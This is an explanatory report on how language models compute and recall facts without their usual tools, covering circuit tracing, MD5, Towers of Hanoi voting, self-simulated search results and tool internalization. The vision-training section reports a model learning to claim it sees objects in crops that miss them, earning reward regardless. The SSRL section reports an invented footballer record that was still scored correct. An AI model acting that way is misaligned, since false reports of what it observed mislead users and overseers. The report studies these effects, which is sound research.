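| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's requests at depth 255 failed because the server was overloaded. Even if those failures count as wrong answers, the interpreter raised Sol's score from 1% to 88%.

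The task is computation-bound, since the prompt contains everything the model needs. The models knew the method, because they could write a program for it, but they could not carry it out in text at that length. The researchers supplied the correct earlier terms every time, so the errors arose within a single answer rather than carrying over from previous ones. Sol's limit lies between the roughly 240 evaluations needed at depth 15 and the 2,000 at depth 127, but the paper reports no results for frontier models between those depths.

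Another experiment, similar to the situation this report covers, tested two smaller models, Qwen3-Thinking with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each model first solved a problem at depth 31 by writing and running code. The researchers then told the model that it could no longer run code, and gave it fresh examples for the next term. The working program and its output stayed in the context, and the model could revise its answer up to three times.

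In 500 trials per model, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 0.2% of the time on its first attempt and 0% after its last revision. The larger model stayed at 0.4%. Both scores are at chance level. Having a correct program in the context did not help these models when they had nothing to run it with, even though simulating it would have taken only about 500 evaluations. Koplow and colleagues did not repeat this test with Sol or Opus, which can handle longer computations.

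### MD5 in 196 tool calls

The more encouraging result concerns MD5, a standard procedure that turns a message into a 128-bit value called a digest. MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers and scrambles them over 64 rounds, each of which needs the exact result of the one before. Changing a single bit changes the whole digest, so a nearly correct computation gives a useless answer. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, broke the procedure into small tools and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b call them in the right order. This takes 196 calls, with three for each round, two at the start and two at the end.

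In the main experiment, the tools were ordinary software functions that did the arithmetic and always returned exact results. The model took the place of the program that calls them. It had to decide which call came next, copy the four numbers from one call to another, and swap their positions after each round.

With the first provider, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests were correct. Another 71 runs produced none, because the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, or because the researchers abandoned the run during development. With a second provider, two runs finished, both with wrong digests, and 71 did not finish. The first provider's success rate was therefore 62% of completed runs and 20% of all runs. Under the simple model, those rates correspond to accuracies of about 99.8% and 99.2% per call. The true figure is hard to estimate without knowing how many of the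 unfinished runs the researchers abandoned.

The errors were systematic. The most common was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. In seven of the longer runs, the model also skipped rounds 40 to 47. No successful run skipped these rounds. A model with this tendency would presumably skip the same rounds on a second attempt, so voting across attempts would not remove the error.

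Success also depended on the harness returning the model's written reasoning to it at each turn. When the harness left the reasoning out, the same model with the same prompt usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text in the visible part of the conversation did not help, apparently because the model had learned to use working notes from one particular place.

Pai and Xian then replaced the tools with a second copy of gpt-oss-120b, so nothing in the loop did exact arithmetic. For each call, the second copy computed the result three times in separate contexts, and the harness returned the majority answer to the first. Pai and Xian report that the two models computed the digest from scratch, but they do not give the number of attempts or successes, so the result shows at most that this is possible.

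The worker's typical mistake was subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³² when a sum grew too large, and voting removed most of these errors. When a run failed, it was nearly always because the first model lost track of the four numbers, and correcting every arithmetic error did not make those runs succeed.

### A million moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took the division of labour further, using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

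Reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle began to fail after five or six disks. Cognizant (2025), whose laboratory led the research, reports that models such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks, even when they had enough tokens to finish.

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, solved the twenty-disk puzzle without a wrong move. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before it answers, and started a new call to the model for every move. An outside program gave the model the current position and the previous move, and the model wrote the next move and the resulting position. The program then put both into the next prompt. The model saw no earlier moves, so its context did not grow and it had no long record of past errors to imitate.

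The program also collected several answers for each move and accepted one only when it was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the correct answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At 99% accuracy, a lead of three leaves about one wrong move in a million, which would give only a 34% chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. A lead of four would raise that chance to about 99%. At 99.9% accuracy, a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. The experiment used a lead of three, so it needed more than three million calls.

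Before counting the votes, the program threw out answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because the researchers had found that such answers were more often wrong. Discarding them removed some errors that several votes might have shared. The method works only if, at every position, the model is more likely to give the correct move than any particular wrong one. Where a wrong move is more likely, extra votes make failure more likely. Someone must also divide the task into small steps beforehand, which is easy for this puzzle because its algorithm is well known.

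### What the harness supplied

The experiments used different models and tasks and left very different amounts of the work to the model, so their success rates do not measure the same thing.

| Experiment | Carries out each operation | Keeps the intermediate values | Vote on each step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koplow and colleagues, no tools, depth 127 | The model | The model | No | 3 of 100 for each model |
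| Pai and Xian, exact tools | Software | The model | No | 21 of 34 completed runs |
| Pai and Xian, second model as tools | A second model, in fresh contexts | The first model | Yes | No success count |
| Meyerson and colleagues | The model, in fresh contexts | Outside program | Yes | All 1,048,575 moves correct |

Much of the contrast comes from how much work each experiment left to the model. In the circuit task, the model had to decide what to do next, evaluate thousands of small expressions and keep all the counts in one unbroken stretch of reasoning. In the main MD5 experiment, the model received an exact result after every call, so it could make bookkeeping errors but not arithmetic errors. In the Hanoi experiment, the outside program did the bookkeeping as well, and voting caught most of the remaining mistakes.

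The effect of removing context depended on where the intermediate values were kept. In Meyerson and colleagues' Hanoi runs, the program passed the complete position and the previous move to every new call, and the model needed nothing else from the history. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns helped some models. In Pai and Xian's MD5 runs, the model had to keep track of the values itself, partly by using its earlier reasoning as notes, and its performance collapsed when that reasoning was removed.

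Voting also has to happen before an error can spread. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased how long computations stayed correct in their addition task. A vote on the final total of a long list cannot repair a mistake made partway through, for the same reason that voting on three complete 196-step runs does not work. The Hanoi program avoided this problem by voting after every move.

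A model that loses its interpreter during an ordinary session has none of this outside help. It can still break the computation into small steps, repeat a step and compare the answers. But the repeats share a context with the first attempt, so they are not independent, and the trace keeps getting longer. The Koplow experiment, in which the model had only its own reasoning, is closer to the case of a withheld tool than the Hanoi puzzle result, which shows what a model and a purpose-built program can do together.

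### What written steps can compute in principle

Theorists have asked whether these limits are built into the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They usually compare it with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any algorithm by reading and writing symbols on a tape, one cell at a time.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t intermediate tokens. Each token records the state the machine entered, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved at that step. To read the current tape symbol, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the machine's position on the tape, then looks for the most recent token that records a write at that position. The token sequence is an execution trace, much like the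 ones in the previous section.

What a transformer can compute depends on how many steps it writes before answering. If it answers immediately, it cannot simulate every finite-state machine, a much simpler device than a Turing machine because it has no tape, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Letting the number of steps grow with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. If the number can grow as fast as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in a similarly bounded time, a class known as P.

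Simulating a Turing machine is a slow way to run a program, because the machine has to move along its tape to reach each value. A program with t steps can need around t² tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete et al., 2026) shows that transformers can instead simulate a machine that accesses any memory cell directly, as real computers do. The number of tokens per instruction grows only with the square of the logarithm of the program's size. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would take about 400 million tokens rather than a trillion.

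These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They also simplify the network. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealized form of attention (the mechanism that looks up earlier tokens) and numerical precision that increases with the length of the computation. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) comes closer to real hardware by using low precision, but its network must still grow, though slowly, with the number of steps. In all these constructions the transformer makes no mistakes, so p is exactly 1. For the models in the experiments above, p is slightly less than 1.

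In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) converted a universal Turing machine, one that can imitate any other, into a list of 2,027 rules. Each rule uses the first two symbols of a string to determine which one or two symbols to add to its end. The first symbol is then deleted. With a suitable prompt, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly. The researchers had removed all randomness from the model's output, so it would presumably apply the rules correctly every time, and in that sense it can run any program.

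At each step, the model only has to match two symbols against a list, and something outside it stores the data, as in the Hanoi experiment. The string can be longer than the model's context, so the researchers used a modified form of text generation that moves along the string and adds each output to its far end. Ordinary chat systems do not generate text this way. The result does not show how reliably the same model would trace a Python loop in its written reasoning.

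### An interpreter built into the weights

In March 2026 the AI company Percepta built a transformer that runs programs without calling a tool. Percepta's *Field Notes* summarise it as "a computer inside a transformer" that runs C programs for millions of steps. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* had already described how to emulate a simple computer by choosing a transformer's weights and running the network in a loop.

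In Percepta's version, described in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), ordinary software first translates the C program into WebAssembly, a set of simple instructions that web browsers can also run. To add 3 and 5, the instructions put 3 and then 5 on a stack, add them and output the result. The transformer, whose weights encode a WebAssembly interpreter, reads the instructions and writes a trace that includes the result, 8. The trace has at most five tokens per instruction.

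The transformer cannot change what it has already written, so it uses the trace as its memory. To read memory cell i, it has to find the latest value stored there. It gives every stored cell j a pair of numbers, (2j, −j²), and takes the dot product of each pair with (i, 1). The resulting score is 2ij − j², which equals i² − (i − j)² and is therefore largest when j equals i.

Because each comparison uses only two numbers, the stored cells can be treated as points on a plane, and a geometric shortcut finds the best match without checking every cell. Lookup time therefore grows only with the logarithm of the trace's length. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. The transformer ran a conventional Sudoku solver and solved a famously difficult puzzle in under three minutes.

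This removes two of the obstacles in this section, errors that build up and traces that become too slow to continue. But the network is tiny, with seven layers, and its reliability comes from the way Percepta made it. Percepta's transformer-vm code repository describes the method as compiling programs directly into transformer weights. Engineers put the interpreter in the weights, whereas a general-purpose model has to learn whatever ability it has to follow code during training.

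Tzamos suggests pairing such a network with a general model, which would hand long calculations to the network and do the rest itself. This combined model would keep its interpreter even if the harness offered no tools. Percepta has not shown how well large models work when trained with the two-number lookups that the method needs. Its demonstration is also not evidence of how often a model such as Opus 4.8 makes mistakes when it traces a program in text.

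## Answering search queries from memory

The computations in the previous section were difficult because they were long, but the prompt contained everything the models needed. Search results contain information from outside the prompt, so a model that simulates them has to recall or guess it.

### A model that searches itself

*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models answer questions this way, which it calls self-search. Its prompt has the model reason inside one pair of tags. If the model lacks some knowledge, it writes a search query inside a second pair and then writes the top search results itself inside a third. It can repeat these steps any number of times before giving its answer inside a fourth. No outside software reads the query, so the model writes the query, the results and the answer in one continuous output.

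In one example, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had to name the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics. It wrote the query "first Nobel Prize in Physics" and then three numbered results, all naming Wilhelm Röntgen and the year 1901. Their agreement adds almost no evidence for the answer because all three came from the same model's memory, whereas agreement among three web pages would be some evidence.

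### Scoring many attempts

Fan and colleagues sampled 16 models up to 1,024 times per question on seven benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks date from 2017 to 2022 and draw mainly on Wikipedia. The seventh, BrowseComp, is a 2025 collection of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check.

The score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model has given K answers to a question and C of them are correct, then

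pass@k = 1 − (K − C choose k) / (K choose k),

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from n. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 3. There are 120 ways to pick three answers, and 56 of them contain no correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. With a single answer, the chance is 20%. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

Scores rose steadily with the number of samples (k). Fan and colleagues fitted the curve pass@k ≈ exp(a × kᵇ) to each model's average over the six older benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B, a is −1.263 and b is −0.183.

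| Samples (k) | Measured pass@k | Fitted pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 28.3% |
| 16 | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| 128 | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| 1,024 | 67.8% | 70.2% |

The formula fits closely, but extrapolating it to larger k is unreliable. Because b is negative, kᵇ shrinks towards zero as k grows and the formula approaches 100%, which would mean the model could eventually answer everything. All nine models with published fits were already below their curves at 1,024 samples.

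In one of the largest gains, Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 35% with a single sample to 87.2% at pass@1024 on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each combine two facts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 81.2% at pass@1024, almost the same as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (81.4%). With enough samples, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B both passed the 10% that OpenAI's o1 scored on BrowseComp, but o1's figure is an ordinary accuracy score, which counts one final answer per question.

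### Reasoning for longer or trying again

Fan and colleagues also tried three ways of spending more tokens on each answer. They turned on the long reasoning mode of Qwen3 models. They split self-search into as many as ten turns, prompting the model separately for the results of each query. They also added "Wait, wait, wait" after an answer to make the model reconsider. None of these beat sampling more short answers with the same number of tokens.

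Reasoning can still help recall. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on simple factual questions without search, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, for every model, and in some cases nearly doubled it. This result can hold alongside that of Fan and colleagues, because they compared equal numbers of tokens rather than equal numbers of answers. One long answer may be better than one short answer but worse than several short answers that use the same total number of tokens.

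Part of the benefit of reasoning did not depend on what the model wrote. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions. The rest of the benefit came mainly from recalling related facts. For example, the model misidentified the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got him right when it listed the earlier kings first. Simulated search results may help in the same way, by putting related facts into the context.

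Wrong facts in a reasoning trace make a correct answer less likely. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces containing only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one error. Harder questions produce more wrong facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. Keeping only traces with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. However, the researchers identified those traces using a model that could search the web, so a model without search could not apply this filter.

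### Choosing among the answers

A pass@k score assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. When no one can, the usual substitute is majority voting. Fan and colleagues found that voting over more samples helped only marginally, and they suggest that the same wrong answer often recurs.

Voting worked for the Towers of Hanoi because the correct move was more likely than any particular wrong one. This may not be true of a half-remembered fact. If a model names the same wrong director for a film in 40% of its answers and the right one in 10%, the right name will almost certainly appear in a large sample but lose the vote. BrowseComp answers are easy to check only for someone who can open the relevant pages. How much a high pass@k matters for dangerous capabilities therefore depends on who can check the answers.

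### Stored facts and lucky guesses

Fan and colleagues conclude from the pass@k scores that models hold much knowledge that a single answer does not reveal. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence for this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article text that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known.

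But repeated sampling also lets a model succeed by guessing. Suppose a question asks for a number, and a model that knows nothing about the subject guesses it correctly once in a hundred attempts. The chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or more than 99.99%. If the model is right only once in a thousand attempts, the chance is still 64%. Questions with two possible answers need only a few attempts. One such question asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. In one printed run, the simulated results described Derrickson as Canadian and the model answered no, while in another they described him as American and it correctly answered yes.

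A model can answer correctly without recalling the right facts, as one BrowseComp example shows. The question describes a footballer who changed clubs in exchange for another player and asks how many league goals he had scored for his old club. The answer is 76. Fan and colleagues had further trained a Llama-3.2-3B model on the benchmark questions, using its own majority answers as the key. The model wrote a search result saying that Daniel Sturridge moved from Manchester City to Liverpool in 2013 after scoring 76 league goals for City. Sturridge actually joined Liverpool from Chelsea, and he scored only a handful of league goals for City. The model's answer was counted as correct even though it had the wrong player and had invented his record.

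The pass@k scores mix facts the model has stored with guesses of this kind, and *SSRL* does not estimate the share of each. A useful control would be to sample the same models 1,024 times on questions about events after their training, where any correct answer must come from inference or luck. The near-tie between the two Llama models on TriviaQA could mean that the smaller model knows almost as much as the larger one, or that 1,024 attempts are too many to show the difference.

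### Training with simulated results

The second half of *SSRL* trains models to answer better in one attempt. It uses reinforcement learning on questions from two of the older benchmarks, with five sampled answers per question. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 if it follows the required format and 0.9 if it doesn't. A wrong answer gets 0.1 if it follows the format and 0 otherwise. To satisfy the format, the model must reason first and follow every query with results. The training calculation skips the tokens inside the results, so the model learns from the reasoning, queries and answers around them. Skipping those tokens improved the scores.

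Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell from 43.1% to 22.4% when the search results came from a frozen copy of the original model instead of the model being trained.

*ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that uses a second model in place of the search engine, to avoid paying for the hundreds of thousands of searches that this kind of training can require. The researchers first recorded a model using a real search engine and labelled the documents as useful or noisy, depending on whether the session ended in a correct answer. They then trained the second model to write either kind on request. While the first model is being trained, it sends the second model a query and receives five documents of about 30 words each.

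The share of noisy documents rises as training goes on. At step i of m, the chance of noise is

pᵢ = pₛ + (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3 × (pₑ − pₛ),

where pₛ and pₑ are the chances at the start and the end. If noise goes from 0 to 50%, it reaches only about 17% at the halfway point, and most of the increase comes late. The first model can therefore learn the basic procedure before the results become unreliable.

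A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Google results averaged 32.5% across seven benchmarks. When trained on a simulator's results instead, it averaged 32.4% with a 3-billion-parameter simulator and 34.0% with a 14-billion-parameter one. It averaged 31.1% when the 14-billion-parameter simulator was prompted but not fine-tuned.

The experiment by Sun and colleagues is good evidence that simulated results can teach a model to use search, but weak evidence that memory can replace search. The simulator's prompt contains the question and its correct answer, which they included to extend the simulator's knowledge. The trained model also gets real Google results during testing.

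### Trained self-search compared with real search

Fan and colleagues compared their trained self-search models with ZeroSearch and with Search-R1, a method that trains a model to search a copy of Wikipedia. ZeroSearch and Search-R1 used Google during the test, while the self-search models used only memory. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on the six older benchmarks for the better of each method's two versions. The last row shows the best result from a test with three settings, in which Google or a local document collection replaced up to one, up to three or all of the results that the self-search models wrote.

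| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-search, memory only | 35.2 | 43.1 | 26.0 | 30.2 |
| Search-R1, with Google | 32.6 | 40.4 | 30.9 | 36.2 |
| ZeroSearch, with Google | 34.0 | 41.5 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| Self-search, with real search | 41.9 | 41.6 | 33.0 | 47.9 |

The claim that self-search beats methods using a real search engine holds only for the Llama models, and even then it depends on the Bamboogle benchmark, where the self-trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.4% and the best competing method 40.3%. On the other five benchmarks, it averaged 40.9%, slightly below Search-R1's 41.3% and ZeroSearch's 41.8%. Without Bamboogle, the smaller Llama model also falls behind both methods.

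The Bamboogle scores may not be comparable, because the two rival methods may have been tested on a different set of questions from the self-search models. All eight of the rival methods' scores on the Llama models could come from a test of 72 questions, and none could come from the full 125. The scores of the two self-search models in the table's Llama columns could come from 125 questions but not from 72.

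The training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 25.0% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 43.1%. A version that received similar training without the search format reached 38.6%, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning in general rather than from simulating a search engine.

Real search then improved three of the four self-trained models, and Qwen2.5-7B gained almost 18 points. Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse, apparently because it had trouble using results it had not written. Real search helped much more on 200 questions sampled from SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts. The four models scored 2.7% to 7.0% from memory and 35% to 51% with real search.

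Fan and colleagues also tried using real search selectively. They always sent the first query to the search engine, but sent later ones only if the model became less certain as it wrote them. This cut the number of searches by 20–42%. Average scores changed by between −3.4 and +1.5 points, so memory could replace some of the searches with little loss in score.

### When the answer has changed

Outdated answer keys can make a model's memory look more accurate than it is. One question in *SSRL* asks when Philadelphia last won the Super Bowl. The self-trained Qwen2.5-7B simulated three searches and answered 2017, the season given in the answer key. But the Philadelphia Eagles had won again in February 2025, six months before the paper appeared. An up-to-date search engine would have returned the newer win, and that correct answer would have been scored as wrong.

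Some questions are safe to answer from memory. Another example in *SSRL* is the question of who was president of the United States the year Citibank was founded. A model needs to recall that the bank was founded in 1812 and that James Madison held office from 1809 to 1817. Both facts are old and widely repeated, and neither will change. Writing a query for each fact can help the model work through them in order, and the simulated results can be as accurate as real ones.

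*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) builds search questions around events of the previous 90 days. One question asks for the title of an art film about diaspora and the search for home, with one artist as both director and lead actor. Another clue is that one of the film's two production companies takes its name from a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. A model can work out from memory that the method is zero-based budgeting, but the film, *Where do I go from Here?*, came out in March 2026. A model whose training data ended in 2025 has no record of the film and cannot work out the title by reasoning longer. It can still write a convincing search result with a plausible title. It might produce the right title if sampled enough times, but it would have no reason to prefer that title to any other.

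### Current models with and without search

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, ran 12 models on the same questions with and without web tools. The set has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. The final answer to each depends on information that appeared after 1 January 2026, although some of the clues are older. These are some of the English results:

| Model | With search | Without search |
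|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.2% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 2.9% |
| GLM-5 | 39.2% | 1.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 31.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.0% | 6.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 lost about four-fifths of its score without search, falling to 9.0%. The remaining score doesn't necessarily show that it recalled the new facts, since a model can sometimes infer or guess an answer from the clues. DeepSeek-V3.2 may also have scored relatively high without search because it wrote the questions.

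Larger models did better with search but not without it. Within the Qwen3.5 family, scores with search rose from 25.0% for the smallest model to 42.0% for the largest. Scores without search stayed below 3%, because size does not extend a model's knowledge beyond the end of its training data. For older questions, *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of small models and their training data, found that accuracy without any source text did rise with model size, as the models memorised more.

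Models score much higher from memory on the original BrowseComp than on *LiveBrowseComp*'s newer questions. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six spring 2026 models on the original without tools and told them to make an educated guess when unsure. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% at pass@4, and search added only 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20.4%, and search added 49.4 points. The models may have memorised some of the benchmark's answers, since Wang and colleagues note that these have leaked into public data. On *LiveBrowseComp*'s own 335 questions, every model scored below 2% without search. With search, average accuracy ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4. Human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, so the new ones were no harder to research. A newer model may know the events behind these questions, but it still won't know about events after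 its own training.

Search also helps with short factual questions and fact-checking, not only with recent news and puzzles with many clues. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a smaller model with search clearly outperformed a larger one without it on the same short factual questions. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), search raised accuracy at checking factual claims by 27.0 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and by 42.1 for gpt-oss-120b.

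A search tool that works but returns nothing useful can be worse than no tool. In another *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, models searched a fixed library of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the correct answers. Average pass@4 for six models fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with this library, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The library still contained irrelevant documents that looked relevant, so this was a harsher test than giving the models a search engine that returns an error. Without search, the models had answered some questions correctly from memory, and the irrelevant results led them away from those answers.

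## Training with tools to work without them

When a tool only processes what a model already has, the model might learn to do that processing itself by practising with the tool. Internalization is a lasting gain in performance without tools that comes from training with them. A higher tool-free score after training is not enough to show it, because more training of any kind might have raised the score. Researchers also need a second model that had the same training without the tools. (The word has another meaning in tool research. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TInR*, train models to memorise the documentation of their tools, and those models still call the tools.)

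### Toolformer with its calls switched off

An early hint came from Toolformer, a 2023 system that placed tool calls in the middle of sentences. Schick and colleagues had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert possible calls into web pages. They ran the calls, kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict, and trained GPT-J on the pages with those calls and results included. They then tested the model with tool calls enabled and disabled, and compared it with a GPT-J trained on web pages without calls. The first three columns show scores on arithmetic word problems, and the last two show scores on general-knowledge questions.

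| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without calls | 9.6 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 45.6 |
| Toolformer, calls off | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 46.7 |
| Toolformer, calls on | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 | 17.7 | 48.8 |

With tool calls disabled, Toolformer kept about a sixth of its gain on the math benchmarks ASDiv and MAWPS and about a twentieth on SVAMP. Schick and colleagues suggest that training on many calls and their results improved the model's own arithmetic. But more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator examples. Toolformer's training text may also have contained more arithmetic than the comparison model's, because the researchers removed pages with no useful call from it. On general-knowledge questions, where the tool was mostly Wikipedia search, the gain with calls disabled was at most about one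 point.

### Gains that do not need the tool

Most of the later evidence comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A crop-and-zoom tool enlarges part of a large photograph to help such a model make out details that would otherwise be too small.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to use this tool, rewarding only correct final answers. They saved copies of each model throughout training and tested every copy with and without the tool on six benchmarks. Their method, called MED, splits the improvement in two:

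change with the tool = change without the tool + change in the tool's advantage.

If accuracy with the tool rises from 50% to 64% and accuracy without it rises from 50% to 60%, then 10 points come from tool-free improvement and 4 from the tool. Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over all of training. The tool-free part made up 70% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 78% for Qwen3-VL, so they attribute over 70% of the progress to better tool-free ability. The calculation ignores whether each part is positive or negative. For Qwen3-VL the tool's part was negative, meaning the model improved faster without the tool than with it.

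The tool may have had nothing to do with these gains, so they do not show internalization. Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool, and the models reached almost the same accuracy when tested without it. Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after training without the tool and 63.6% after training with it. For Qwen3-VL, the scores were 67.8% and 68.1%.

The tool training mainly taught the models to avoid being misled by the tool. They made fewer errors after calling it on questions they could already answer without it, but got little better at using it on questions they still could not answer alone. Showing the models the tool's description but forbidding calls lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 5.8 points and Qwen3-VL's by 13.0 points compared with not mentioning the tool.

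A model can learn to ignore what the tool returns. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, repeated the training of DeepEyes, another crop-and-zoom model. Its accuracy without the tool on V\*, a test of finding small details, rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They also gave the model crops that missed the object it was asked about. It claimed to see the object in 51.7% of these crops at the start of training and in all of them by the end. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many training questions did not require zooming, so the model earned its reward whether or not it looked at the crop. They instead train on questions that the current model answers more accurately when it has the correct crop.

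### What survives in the model's copy of the image

The average scores in Ma and colleagues' comparison could hide a small effect on particular questions. Cui and colleagues looked for one in *Tool-to-Self*, published in November 2026. They trained the same model with and without tools, four times each. With tools, the score rose faster at first and reached a higher peak (0.76, against 0.72), but then declined, while the score without tools kept rising. The tool's advantage peaked at 6.4 percentage points early in training and shrank to 3.6, perhaps because the model had learned to do part of what the tool did.

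To find out which part, they separated the questions by what the model could see. A vision-language model usually works from a reduced copy of the image, whereas a tool can use the original. Suppose a street photograph contains a house number 40 pixels high and a phone number 12 pixels high, and the model receives a copy at a quarter of the width and height. The house number is then 10 pixels high and probably still readable, but the phone number is only 3 pixels high and illegible.

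The test uses questions that the model gets wrong on its own but right with the tool's output. The researchers shrink the image as the model would, enlarge it again, and run the same tool on this blurred copy. If the new output still leads to the right answer, the question is computation-bound, because the model's copy of the image already contained the evidence. If not, the question is information-bound. In the example, a text-reading tool would still find the house number but not the phone number.

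Cui and colleagues then define the internalization rate as the share of these questions that the model trained with tools answers correctly and the model trained without them gets wrong, when neither has tools. On computation-bound questions, the rate peaked at about 0.19 and fell back to 0.14. On information-bound questions, it stayed near 0.02, which the researchers treat as noise. When they gave the model information-bound images at higher resolution, the rate rose almost to the level of the computation-bound ones, so missing detail, rather than some other difficulty in the questions, had kept it low.

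The rate counts questions that only the tool-trained model answered correctly, without subtracting those that only the other model answered correctly. It can therefore be positive even when average accuracy barely differs, as in Ma and colleagues' results. Even two equally good models would disagree on some questions, probably more often on those within their reach than on those where neither can see the evidence, so the true noise level for computation-bound questions may be higher than 0.02.

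### Withdrawing the tools during training

Ordinary tool training rewards the model for right answers but not for retaining what it learns from using tools. Tool-to-Self directly trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to retain it. One tool reads text, another turns charts into tables, and a third locates objects and crops the image around them.

Training starts with worked examples that a much larger model assembles from questions the tools helped to answer. Each example contains reasoning, a tool request, the tool's output and an answer. The model being trained learns to predict the tool's output as well as the text around it. Cui and colleagues get these outputs by running the tool on the lower-resolution image, and if the evidence is missing, they raise the resolution or discard the question. Otherwise the model would learn to make up details it cannot see.

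Reinforcement learning follows. Each tool has an execution probability, the chance that the harness will run a request for it. This begins at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over the first 500 of 600 training steps. At a probability of 0.6, the harness runs about six requests in ten, and for the other four the model must write the result itself and continue from it. The real tool still runs out of the model's sight, so the training software can compare the two results. The reward is

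R = A + 0.5 × M,

where A is the reward for the final answer and M is the average match between the model's simulated results and the real ones. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the model simulates two results, with matches of 0.9 and 0.5. Then M is 0.7 and the total is 1.35. A wrong answer with two perfect simulations would earn only 0.5.

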